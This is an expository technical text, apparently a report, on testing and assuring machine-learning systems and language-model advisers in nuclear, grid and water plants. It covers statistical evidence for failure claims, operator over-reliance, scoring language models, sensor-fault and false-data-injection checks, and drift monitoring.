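Some industries already limit how much they rely on complex software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In a related arrangement, self-driving cars often have a monitor that checks the main system and can switch to a fallback. If the monitor is a learned classifier, as in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 example, evidence is needed for the monitor instead.

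A safeguard also needs a clear physical limit to enforce. A pressure switch can stop a pump, but no equally simple device can detect a leak or a case of sepsis that a model has missed. In those cases the existing patrols, alarms or clinical checks have to continue, and the operator can claim only what the model and those checks achieve together.

### Choosing between testing and design

An operator can estimate how much testing a claim needs by dividing three by the claimed failure probability or hourly failure rate. Testing can support the claim if at least that many realistic, independent demands or hours are available before the system next changes. Otherwise, the operator should weaken the claim or redesign the system so that a weaker claim about the learned part is enough.

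| Claim about the learned part | Failure-free evidence for 95% | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | Staged tests |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | Automated staged tests on a fixed version |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | Tests only if they are fast and realistic; otherwise an independent safeguard |
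| At most 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | Records from many identical units on a fixed version |
| At most 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | System design, with tests of each part |

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing required, but the operator should also report the result for an assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the claim, to show how much the claim depends on the prior. Simulation can guide the choice of tests, but it can support a numerical claim only after comparison with plant records. If testing cannot establish a claim and no independent safeguard is possible, the learned system should not have control, and the conventional method should keep the safety function.

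## Testing advice to operators, including advice from language models

A machine-learning system that controls nothing can still cause harm if an operator follows its bad advice. Tests should therefore measure the operator's decisions, which the system's accuracy alone does not predict.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure both, because someone who rejects all advice will catch every error. People can also rely too much on a system when it gives no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users who overlooked problems because an automated system had not flagged them, so a test needs some cases where the system fails to give a warning it should.

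### A worked example: accurate advice that makes decisions worse

Suppose a waterworks has a system that reads pump alarms and advises operators to inspect the pump or wait. Over 1,000 alarms, its advice is right 980 times. All 20 errors involve an unusual fault that floods the pump room. The system mistakes it for harmless vibration, but experienced staff usually recognise it. A flood costs £100,000. The operators' other mistakes are unnecessary inspections, which cost £500 each.

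| Who decides | Correct decisions on the 980 alarms with right advice | Correct decisions on the 20 alarms with wrong advice | Overall accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 900 | 18 | 91.8% | £240,000 |
| System alone | 980 | 0 | 98.0% | £2,000,000 |
| Operators with the system | 970 | 4 | 97.4% | £1,605,000 |

The advice cuts the number of mistakes from 82 to 26 but makes them almost seven times as expensive. Operators accept 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent, and reject 1 per cent of the right ones. Without the system they would have missed two of the 20 faults, so the advice leads to 14 more floods.

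At these costs, and if operators accepted wrong advice just as often, the system would be worth having only if it were wrong less than once in about 2,000 alarms. A supplier who reported only the three accuracy figures would make the system look like a clear success.

### Designing the test

The waterworks can collect these figures in a simulator by giving each operator a series of past alarms, some with the system's advice and some without. It varies which alarms come with advice between operators, so it can compare decisions on the same alarm with and without advice, and no operator sees an alarm twice. It also scores the system on the same alarms without an operator.

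At the natural error rate, a session of 50 alarms would contain only one wrong recommendation. The company therefore has to include more, and should use errors the system really made on archived data or in shadow mode. But if half the advice is wrong, operators will soon stop trusting it. A reasonable compromise is to begin with a long run of correct advice and then add a few errors. The company should report the results for right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by how often each occurs in service. If twelve operators each see ten wrong recommendations, their 120 decisions provide much less evidence than 120 independent ones, because one careless operator can account for many of the mistakes.

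When a test compares operators with and without AI advice, both groups need the same conventional tools. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared two groups in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Both had on-screen procedures, and one also received AI suggestions. If the comparison group had used paper procedures, the measured effect of the AI would have included the benefit of having procedures on screen.

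Recording what operators do before they decide is also useful. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), another study with a simulated formaldehyde plant, identified some measures of behaviour that help predict how well people respond to alarms.

### What studies of operators have found

The most informative large test comes from hospitals. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past patients and rate their concern about each. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

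*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The study measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100 per cent means that they were more concerned about patients who were not emergencies than about those who were. Some of the misleading predictions concerned cases that nurses handled easily without help, as in the pump example.

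These figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the tool would help or harm on average. Most participants were undergraduates. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience and report that, across studies, neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that experts doing familiar work are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when domain experts did tasks that matched their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. But Stein (2026) concludes in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*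 that even very accurate systems lead experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear power to check less and consider fewer explanations. The literature does not settle this disagreement, so a company needs to test its own staff on their own work.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that a decision-support system in process control can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. However, their awareness of what the plant is doing may decline as they come to depend on the system's guidance. A test that stops when the operator makes the right choice would miss this decline, which matters most when the support system fails. Pausing the simulator to ask operators about the state of the plant, and ending with a session without the support system, would help reveal it.

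Evidence from grid and nuclear control rooms is thinner. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes how TenneT's GridOptions tool offers operators several plans to prevent overloaded lines, but does not show whether operators choose better plans with it. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* reports no standard method for evaluating grid dispatchers' assistance systems. The European project AI4REALNET has drawn up 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database, and these could become a starting point.

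*Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* used 23 students in its experiment and explains that licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit because of their shifts and training. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2022), says that much of its guidance on human factors rests on research from other fields. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) write that AI diagnostic models perform well but that researchers have said little about how to present their diagnoses to operators.

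### What explanations and confidence displays change

Explanations, which suppliers often offer as the remedy for over-reliance, can help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, people who saw the reasoning behind advice used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments in which greater transparency reduced errors overall but possibly increased over-reliance when the model was wrong.

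In the nursing study, some participants followed a wrong prediction even though the explanation beside it, a set of notes on the patient's data, did not support it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the notes had very little influence once a solid red bar showed the algorithm's recommendation. CISA advises operators to ask for explanations but says it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT.

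Displaying the system's confidence had no net effect in the transparency experiment. When confidence was low, people rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Changing when advice appears can have a similar result. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, not showing the advice from the start could reduce over-reliance but risked more under-reliance, and overall performance did not change. A company that measured only over-reliance would have counted either change as an improvement.

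A study of air traffic controllers shows why operators' opinions of advice cannot replace measurements of their decisions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) gave 11 experienced controllers and 10 students software that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed route, while the other added a heatmap of safe and unsafe alternatives. The heatmap slightly reduced mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the tool, but it did not change how much they thought the tool would improve their work. In interviews, however, the experienced controllers preferred the plain display and warned that the heatmap could hide critical information. The study did not measure whether either display led to safer decisions.

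Operators' trust in a system is also a poor substitute for testing its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports only a weak relationship between how much people trusted a system and how often they followed its advice, and notes that a high workload can make people comply more without trusting more. People can also misjudge how much a system helps them. AI Frontiers cites a study in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

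### Language models on nuclear and power-grid tasks

Large language models are harder to test because they can answer almost any question, so there is no fixed list of outputs to check. One solution is to use a standard that the industry already applies to people. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on 14 past papers from the general-knowledge part of the US reactor operators' exam. A plant can run this model on one workstation without sending data outside. Each paper has about 50 multiple-choice questions, and the pass mark is 80 per cent.

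| Version of the model | Questions correct | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 51.9% | 0 |
| With passages retrieved from engineering handbooks (better of two methods) | 64.6% | 0 |
| Trained on 3,577 practice questions | 75.6% | 4 |
| Trained, with retrieved passages (better of two methods) | 79.8% | 8 |

Luck strongly affects whether a model passes when its accuracy is close to the pass mark, so passing eight of 14 papers does not necessarily mean that the model is competent just over half the time. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, a model that has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58 per cent of the time, or roughly eight times in 14. A model with a 90 per cent chance on each question would pass about 99 per cent of the time.

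The best score may also be slightly too high because the practice questions and most of the exam questions came from the regulator's question bank. Hwang and colleagues removed exact copies, but reworded versions remained. More importantly, the exam leaves out plant-specific rules and emergency procedures, which a control-room assistant would need most. To get a licence, people must also pass a site-specific exam and an operating test.

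In other tests, a model performs a task. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides 121 cases in which a model must turn an engineer's written request into working code for an optimal power flow calculation, which finds the best way to run a grid within its limits. Experts supplied the correct code for each case. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) also uses executable tests, but for agents, which are models that can carry out several steps and use other software. Running the result can expose a plan that reads well but would overload a line. The test still needs an expert's reference answer, because code can run without errors but solve the wrong problem.

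*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to recommend which other lines to switch off after a utility has shut off some to prevent wildfires. The model first learns to copy the answers of an optimiser that uses simplified equations for the grid. Agreement with that optimiser is a useful first test, but engineers would still have to check each plan with a full simulation.

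A trial on a small reactor testbed provides less evidence about performance. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model, guided the change from idle to power generation in 5 per cent steps with 30-second pauses. It asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous, which is the right behaviour, but one start-up scenario cannot show how often an operator could expect it.

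### Scoring a language model for use in a plant

A utility can write its own test from its procedures, drawings and maintenance records. It should score four things separately, because the average score can be good even when an answer is dangerous.

| Measure | How to score it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of answers that two engineers judge to match the plant's current documents | A valve setting from a withdrawn procedure |
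| Abstention | Share of unanswerable questions the model declines, and share of answerable ones it declines | An invented limit for a pump that no document covers |
| Consistency | Share of questions it answers correctly in every one of ten runs | Steps that change order between runs |
| Unsafe recommendations | Number of answers containing an action that engineers prohibited before the test | Advice to open a pump before isolating it |

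Ordinary exams are a poor test of abstention because a blank answer and a wrong one both score zero, so guessing always pays. The utility can instead give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile only when:

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, so p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. The utility should base the penalty on the harm a wrong action would cause, and state the penalty in the model's instructions.

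A supplier may instead report how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. This rate excludes the questions the model got right, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers a user would receive. Suppose one model gets 98 of 100 questions right and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest, while another gets 60 right and guesses on only 5 per cent of the rest. The first has a much higher guessing rate but gives about one wrong answer, while the second gives two. A rate measured on general knowledge may also change when the model can search a plant's documents.

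Testers need repeated runs to measure consistency because developers usually build some randomness into language models. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it will answer a given question correctly ten times in a row only 60 per cent of the time. If it gets the same 5 per cent of questions wrong every time, asking again will not reveal the errors. The test should also include reworded questions, since two operators seldom describe a fault the same way.

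Estimating the rate of unsafe answers requires the largest sample. By the earlier rule, 300 independent answers with none unsafe support a claim that at most one answer in 100 is unsafe. If staff ask 50 questions a day, that limit allows one unsafe answer every two days. Operators who accepted 80 per cent of these would act on nearly three a week. The utility therefore has to combine the model's error rate with the over-reliance measured in the simulator. It should also repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

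### Advice or decision

CISA and its partner agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. Their main reason is that a model can mislead people with a plausible but false answer. However, they accept that such models can support decisions, automate routine tasks and improve maintenance schedules.

Developers mostly promote language models for these supporting jobs. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) argue that an assistant could shorten grid studies by running repetitive simulations and exploring more options than engineers can by hand. It could also help trainees, whom experienced operators now have little time to teach. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States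 use a physics-based tool to diagnose faults in nuclear plants and a language model to help present the results clearly.

Both proposals leave the calculation to conventional software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) identifies this design as increasingly central to power-system agents. One agent in that survey also tests its plan in an isolated environment and can reverse it before anyone accepts it. These precautions reduce numerical errors, but the model can still give the solver the wrong problem or describe a correct result misleadingly. Tests should therefore compare what the operator reads with the solver's output.

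The agencies' and developers' positions are compatible only if the operator actually makes the decision. If a simulator test shows that staff approve most of the wrong switching plans they see, the model is in effect making those decisions, regardless of the written procedure. The utility should then restrict the model to tasks where someone has time to check its answer, such as drafting a maintenance plan. For urgent decisions, it should require a check independent of the model, such as a reading from a separate instrument.

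## Deciding whether live measurements can be believed

A separate instrument is a useful check only if its own reading is sound. Engineers can correct archived readings months later, but a controller or model has to use a live reading almost at once. Some models use the reading without checking it. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that predicts machine faults at several sites. The system's design assumes that every sensor stays calibrated and belongs to the machine named in the records, and it includes no separate check for sensor faults.

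### How readings go wrong

Suppose the true pressure in a water main is 5.0 bar, with small normal fluctuations. The table shows what a control room might receive instead.

| Fault | What the control room receives | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A steady 5.3 bar | Comparison with another sensor |
| Slow drift | 5.0 bar in January, 5.3 bar in June | The same comparison, tracked over months |
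| Stuck value | Exactly 5.02 bar for six hours, without the usual flicker | Limit on how long a reading may stay identical |
| Noise | Readings that jump between 4.5 and 5.5 bar | Limit on the scatter over a few minutes |
| Loss | No reading, or a repeat of the last one | Count of missing and repeated messages |
| Delay | A correct reading from ten minutes ago | Age of the timestamp |
| Clock error | A correct reading with a timestamp an hour out | Comparison with a reference clock |
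| Wrong scaling | 72.5 bar, because software treats pounds per square inch as bar | Range limit |
| Deliberate alteration | Any value the attacker chooses | Message authentication, or evidence from outside the network |

Drift is hard to notice because no single reading looks wrong. In the example, it adds only about 0.002 bar a day. But Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2022) report in *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks* that drift makes wastewater plants less efficient.

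Which sensor fault does the most harm depends on the model using the readings. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, introduced one fault at a time into the inputs of forecasting models and left the true outcomes unchanged. On data from a wind turbine, two models were slightly more accurate than a third when the inputs were clean, but the third had the lowest error when each model was tested under its own worst fault. Noise did the most damage when models forecast one quantity, such as the turbine's power, but missing or stuck readings usually did more damage than noise when models forecast every sensor's readings at once.

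None of the seven methods tested for making the models more robust helped consistently. The severity of the faults was set to make the data sets comparable, so a utility should repeat the test with faults from its own maintenance log before picking a model.

### The checks, from cheapest to most demanding

Range and rate limits come first because they need only one sensor, but they catch little beyond gross errors such as the reading of 72.5 bar. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, altered recordings from a working liquid-sodium test loop. A simple limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate across eight kinds of alteration was zero until the alterations pushed readings beyond the sensors' normal bounds. Even then, it flagged only 11 per cent of the altered readings.

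Checks on the rate of change can miss constant offsets, which move every reading equally and leave the differences between readings unchanged. They can also miss frozen sensors, whose readings change even less than those of healthy ones. In Blakely's study, a detector that worked from rates of change did no better than guessing on offsets and rated frozen sensors as slightly less suspicious than normal ones. Detectors that compared levels found the frozen sensors easily. A plant therefore needs both kinds of check, plus a rule that flags readings that stay identical for too long. That rule has to run on the raw feed, because a data historian that discards small changes can make a healthy sensor look stuck.

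Timestamps come next because later checks compare readings with each other. If pressure is falling by 0.1 bar a minute and two sensors' clocks differ by five minutes, the sensors will appear to disagree by 0.5 bar even when both are working properly. Each reading should carry the time the sensor took it. If a gateway adds the arrival time instead, the timestamp will hide any delay between the sensor and the gateway.

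Message authentication protects readings from tampering on their way to the control room. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the codes differ. Adding a counter to each message lets the receiver reject old messages that are sent again. A valid code does not show that the sensor was right, and an attacker who has taken over a controller can attach a valid code to a false value. NIST's draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), open for public comment through 30 November, expands the agency's advice on monitoring OT networks.

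The next check compares redundant sensors, which measure the same thing. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so a third is needed for a majority vote.

The most demanding check compares readings with a physical model. If flow meters show 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour entering a reservoir and 800 leaving, and the reservoir's surface covers 500 square metres, the level should rise by 40 centimetres an hour. If the level gauge shows a rise of only 10 centimetres, one of the three instruments is wrong or the reservoir is leaking. The calculation cannot show which, so software that automatically "corrects" the gauge could hide a real leak.

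### State estimation on a small case

State estimation combines many imperfect readings into the best single picture of a system. The simplest case has three meters that measure one quantity, each with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. They read 100.2, 99.8 and 106.0. The best estimate is their average, 102.0, and the residuals (reading minus estimate) are −1.8, −2.2 and 4.0. The test adds up their squares, each divided by the meter's variance, which is 1 here:

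(−1.8)² + (−2.2)² + 4.0² = 24.1

If all three meters are working properly, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings (three) minus the number of quantities estimated (one). The sum would then exceed 9.2 only 1 per cent of the time, so the software flags the set of readings when it does.

The software finds the bad meter by leaving out each meter in turn and testing the other two. Two readings have one degree of freedom, so the limit is 6.6. The sum is 19.2 without the first meter, 16.8 without the second and 0.08 without the third. Only the last is within the limit, so the software identifies the third meter as the bad one.

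The test often misses smaller errors. It would detect an error of 2 in one meter only about 12 per cent of the time, and an error of 3.5 about half the time. Lowering the limit would catch more, but the test already produces many false alarms. If it runs once a minute, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about 14 a day from healthy meters. Reducing that to one a year would require a limit of 26.3, and the reading of 106.0 would then pass. It is better to keep the limit at 9.2 and require three failures in a row before raising an alarm, as with the detectors described earlier.

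A power grid uses the same method with many more unknowns. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the simplified version as:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the grid, H describes how the state determines each reading, and e contains the meters' errors. The software finds the x that best fits the readings, then tests the residuals.

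In a large grid, one bad meter may not raise the total enough to fail the test. A standard test grid with 300 nodes has 1,122 meters, which leaves about 820 degrees of freedom. When all the meters are healthy, the total averages about 820, and its 99 per cent limit is about 920. A meter that is wrong by six standard deviations adds at most 36 on average, so the total will usually still pass. Engineers therefore also divide each meter's residual by its expected size, remove the meter with the largest result, and repeat the calculation.

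### Errors that agree with one another

Now suppose the third meter is healthy and reads 100.0. The sum of the squared residuals is 0.08. If all three readings then shift by 6, to 106.2, 105.8 and 106.0, the average also shifts by 6, so the residuals do not change. The set still passes, although every reading is wrong.

Liu and colleagues proved that if false readings match what some other possible state of a power grid would produce, the estimate moves to that state and the residuals stay the same. No limit on the residuals can detect this, because the test measures only disagreement among the readings. Bad readings that partly agree can also make a good meter's residual the largest, so the software removes that meter's reading instead of a bad one.

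The attack is harder to carry out than the mathematics might suggest, because an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the grid and would have to alter the readings before the control room used them. Liu and colleagues call these strong requirements, and they demonstrated the attack in simulations with a simplified grid model. But sensors can also be wrong in a consistent way without an attacker, for example when a technician calibrates three of them against one faulty gauge.

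Adding sensors of the same kind helps little if they share a weakness, as with the pump controller and its pressure switch. If two sensors are each wrong one time in 1,000 and a tenth of their faults come from a shared cause, they will both be wrong at the same time about 100 times as often as they would if their faults were independent.

### Defences that add independent evidence

A protected reference meter has its own wiring and calibration, and few people have access to it. Suppose the utility adds a protected meter to the three shifted meters, and it reads 100.1. The sum of squares rises to 26.2, above the limit of 11.3 for four readings, so the readings now fail the test, as they should. But the protected meter has the largest residual, so the usual rule would remove the only correct reading. The software must therefore never remove a protected meter automatically. Utilities should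 put these meters where a false reading would change an important decision, and at points that no other meter can check. According to Liu and colleagues, grid engineers have used phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current with precise timing, as backup at points that no other meter can check.

Diverse sensors measure related quantities by different physical principles. A float switch and a pressure gauge can both show that a tank is full, but sediment that blocks the gauge's inlet may not affect the float. Diversity reduces the number of faults that can affect both sensors, but it adds more types of equipment to maintain. The instruments also need separate power and data connections, or one cut cable can cut off readings from both.

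Physical watermarking tests whether sensor readings reflect the plant's current state. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks the readings for their effects, which an old recording would not contain.

The check takes longer when the changes are smaller. Suppose a controller nudges a pump up or down at random once a minute, and each nudge moves the pressure by 0.2 standard deviations of its normal noise. The software reverses the sign of the deviations that follow downward nudges, then averages them all. The average should be about 0.2 if the readings are live and about zero if they are old. After 900 nudges, or 15 hours, the standard error is 0.033 (1 ÷ √900), so a threshold of 0.1 lies three standard errors from both values. With nudges twice as large, the check would take less than four hours but would disturb the process more. The example assumes that the noise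 is independent and that each nudge's effect ends within a minute. Watermarking would not reveal a simple bias, because a sensor that reads too high still responds to the pump.

The simplest outside check is to have someone read a mechanical gauge and phone in the reading. A neighbouring utility's meter can also provide a check if it is on a separate network. These checks are slow, so they suit a daily comparison or a suspected attack better than second-by-second control.

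Published figures on speed and resource use are a poor guide to choosing among such defences. The methods that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed ranged from checks that take less than a millisecond to ones that greatly slowed the model. Few of the studies measured how much memory, energy or communication the methods needed. A utility can get its own figures by adding known faults to a copy of its live data. For each defence, it should record the number of faults found, the number of false alarms, the delay and the staff hours needed.

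### Two incidents

On 13 September 2018, gas explosions and fires damaged 131 buildings in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts. One person died, and 22 people went to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), traces the accident to pressure readings from the wrong pipe.

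A regulator station reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi, the pressure that household appliances used. It had two regulators in series, one of them a backup. Each measured the outgoing pressure through a sensing line, a small tube that ran to the main. The gas company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one, but both sensing lines still ran to the old main when a crew isolated it shortly before 4 p.m.

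When the pressure in the disused pipe fell, both regulators opened fully, which sent high-pressure gas towards people's homes. The sensing lines transmitted the pressure in the old pipe correctly and the two readings agreed, so comparing them would have shown nothing wrong.

Other instruments did show the danger. The company's monitoring centre recorded a sudden rise in pressure at 3:57 p.m. and received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04. The controller called a technician two minutes later, because the centre could monitor the system but not control it. A technician identified the faulty station and began to shut it down at about 4:30. These independent readings were not connected to any device that could stop the gas in time.

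The NTSB concluded that a formal risk assessment would have identified the human error that opened both pressure regulators. It also found that sensing lines and regulators alone were not the best protection for low-pressure systems, and it asked the federal pipeline regulator to ensure that one mistake or equipment failure could not cause such an accident. The pressure regulators used no machine learning, but a learned controller with the same two inputs could have made the same error.

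In the second case, attackers falsify data deliberately. Since at least March 2026, Iranian-affiliated attackers have disrupted controllers in US water, energy and local-government systems. The FBI and CISA found that, besides putting false data on operators' screens as described earlier, the attackers had changed the controllers' programs in ways that disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions. Equipment could then enter an unsafe state without warning to the operator.

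At one site, the altered program kept the instructions that later stages needed but overrode those that held the equipment within safe limits. Normal output was therefore weak evidence that the controller was sound. Message authentication between the controller and the screen would not have helped if the controller itself was sending the false values. A pressure switch with its own wiring might have helped, as might regularly comparing the controller's program with a trusted copy.

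### Learned checks on simulated and real plants

Fixed limits and physical models take effort to write, so researchers have tried building detectors that learn from data what normal readings look like. Blakely tested 11 such detectors on a widely used chemical-plant simulator and on the sodium loop. The same rules generated the alterations for both, with sizes scaled to each plant's normal range. Each detector was allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.1 per cent of normal samples, or about three false alarms a day with a sample every 30 seconds.

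The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged, for alterations that stayed within normal limits. The classical detectors use older statistical methods such as PCA.

| Alteration | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with missing readings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Added noise and lost precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
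| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Linked sensors moved together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| False oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the seven alterations, the neural detection rates fall from 49 per cent on the simulator to 4 per cent on the real plant, while the classical rates fall from 86 to 72 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the classical group, which had four detectors to choose from, while the neural group had two. Despite these drops, a buyer could still use a simulator to draw up a shortlist, because the detectors ranked similarly on both plants, though about 22 per cent of pairs changed order.

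No detector found the replayed readings. They came from normal operation, so their values were not unusual, and detecting them requires other evidence, such as a message counter or a watermark. The classical detectors did catch falsified readings from linked sensors that moved together, which a consistency test should miss. This was probably because the false values were unusual for a loop that ran in a steady state in 96 per cent of the recorded segments. Such values would stand out less in a plant that often changes its load, and true readings from new conditions could look just as suspicious.

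Blakely thinks neural detectors might do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change state, but did not test this. The detectors were trained on the unaltered data from the test period, so the figures do not show how they would perform on later data. The alterations were also not adapted to the detector, as a skilled attacker's might be.

Other work supports the warning about simulators. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the same simulated process and on real pilot-scale distillation plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those usually reported for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. *NoBOOM*, which provides labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, also concludes that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement for real data.

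The problem extends to simple sensors. *Data Quality Audit and Bivariate Temperature-Humidity Analysis of a Long-Term LoRaWAN Network* (2026) describes a clustering method that finds unusual readings, but the settings that worked on synthetic data failed on the real network. The researchers had also planned to look for drift using carbon dioxide readings, but an audit found none in the multi-year archive, so they switched to predicting humidity from temperature.

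A utility should start with limit checks, redundancy checks and a classical detector, and add a neural detector only if it finds more faults in the plant's own records at the same false-alarm rate. It should also use detectors that measure different things, since one that tracks levels and another that tracks changes will miss different faults.

### What to do at each level of doubt

A plant does not have to stop every time a data check fails. Gopinath and colleagues argue that the response should depend on the evidence, and can range from normal use, through closer monitoring or limited use, to discarding the data or switching to a fallback. The table applies a similar scale to a model that schedules pumps for a reservoir with two level gauges.

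| Response | When to use it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every check passes | Uses the reading normally |
| Flag | A check fails briefly, or the gauges differ too little to change a decision | Uses the reading, tells the operator and records the doubt |
| Substitute | One gauge is clearly wrong and independent evidence supports the other | Uses the good gauge, or an estimate from the flow meters, for a limited time |
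| Restrict use | The gauges disagree and nobody knows which is right | Keeps the pumps within limits that are safe for both readings |
| Switch to the fallback | There are signs of tampering, or no independent evidence is left | Disconnects the model and uses conventional control or manual operation |

Restricting how doubtful measurements are used can keep a service running while staff investigate. If a reservoir's two gauges read 3.0 and 4.2 metres, the system can use 4.2 to decide whether to add water and 3.0 to decide how much to supply. The reservoir then neither overflows nor runs dry, whichever gauge is right, though the pumps may cost more to run.

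A substitute measurement needs an expiry time because its error can grow. If both gauges fail, the software could estimate the level from the flow meters. If the inflow meter reads 1 per cent high, the error in the estimate for the earlier reservoir grows by 10 cubic metres an hour, or 2 centimetres of depth. With a safety margin of 20 centimetres, the estimate is usable for at most ten hours, and for less if an error in the outflow meter adds to the first.

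Soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity no instrument measures continuously, have the same weakness. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that their estimates can drift and that new laboratory samples and retraining may take hours or days. It proposes software that reads shift logs and maintenance records to judge whether an error comes from a biased measurement, a change of scale or a change in load. The cause matters because recalibrating a sensor will not fix a model that no longer suits the load.

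The fallback must not depend on the doubtful reading or on the controller that may be under attack. Engineers must also decide in advance what each device does when it loses its signal. In the Merrimack Valley, the regulators responded to a lost signal as if the pressure were low, which was the dangerous response. A better design would have closed a separate valve when downstream pressure rose too high, whatever the regulators' sensing lines showed.

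Operators need to know which response is in effect and why. Only one of the 27 studies that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed reported telling an operator about unfamiliar data, and none measured how operators interpreted or acted on evidence about data quality. A utility should therefore test these warnings in a simulator, as it would any other advice.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation, or it may switch back and forth every few minutes. After an ordinary fault, it may be enough for the sensor to agree with a calibrated instrument for a day. After suspected tampering, agreement between networked sensors is weak evidence, so engineers should read the instruments by hand and compare the controller's program with a trusted copy before they reconnect the model.

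## Watching performance in service and deciding when to stop relying on the system

A model can become less accurate even when every reading it receives is correct, because the plant, its customers or the model itself has changed. Engineers call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "concept drift". The table gives an example of each kind of change for the generator fleet.

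| What has changed | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The generators run at a higher load than in the training records | A distribution test, which compares recent inputs with the training data |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | A new lubricant makes failing bearings vibrate less | A sequential test, which follows the model's errors over time |
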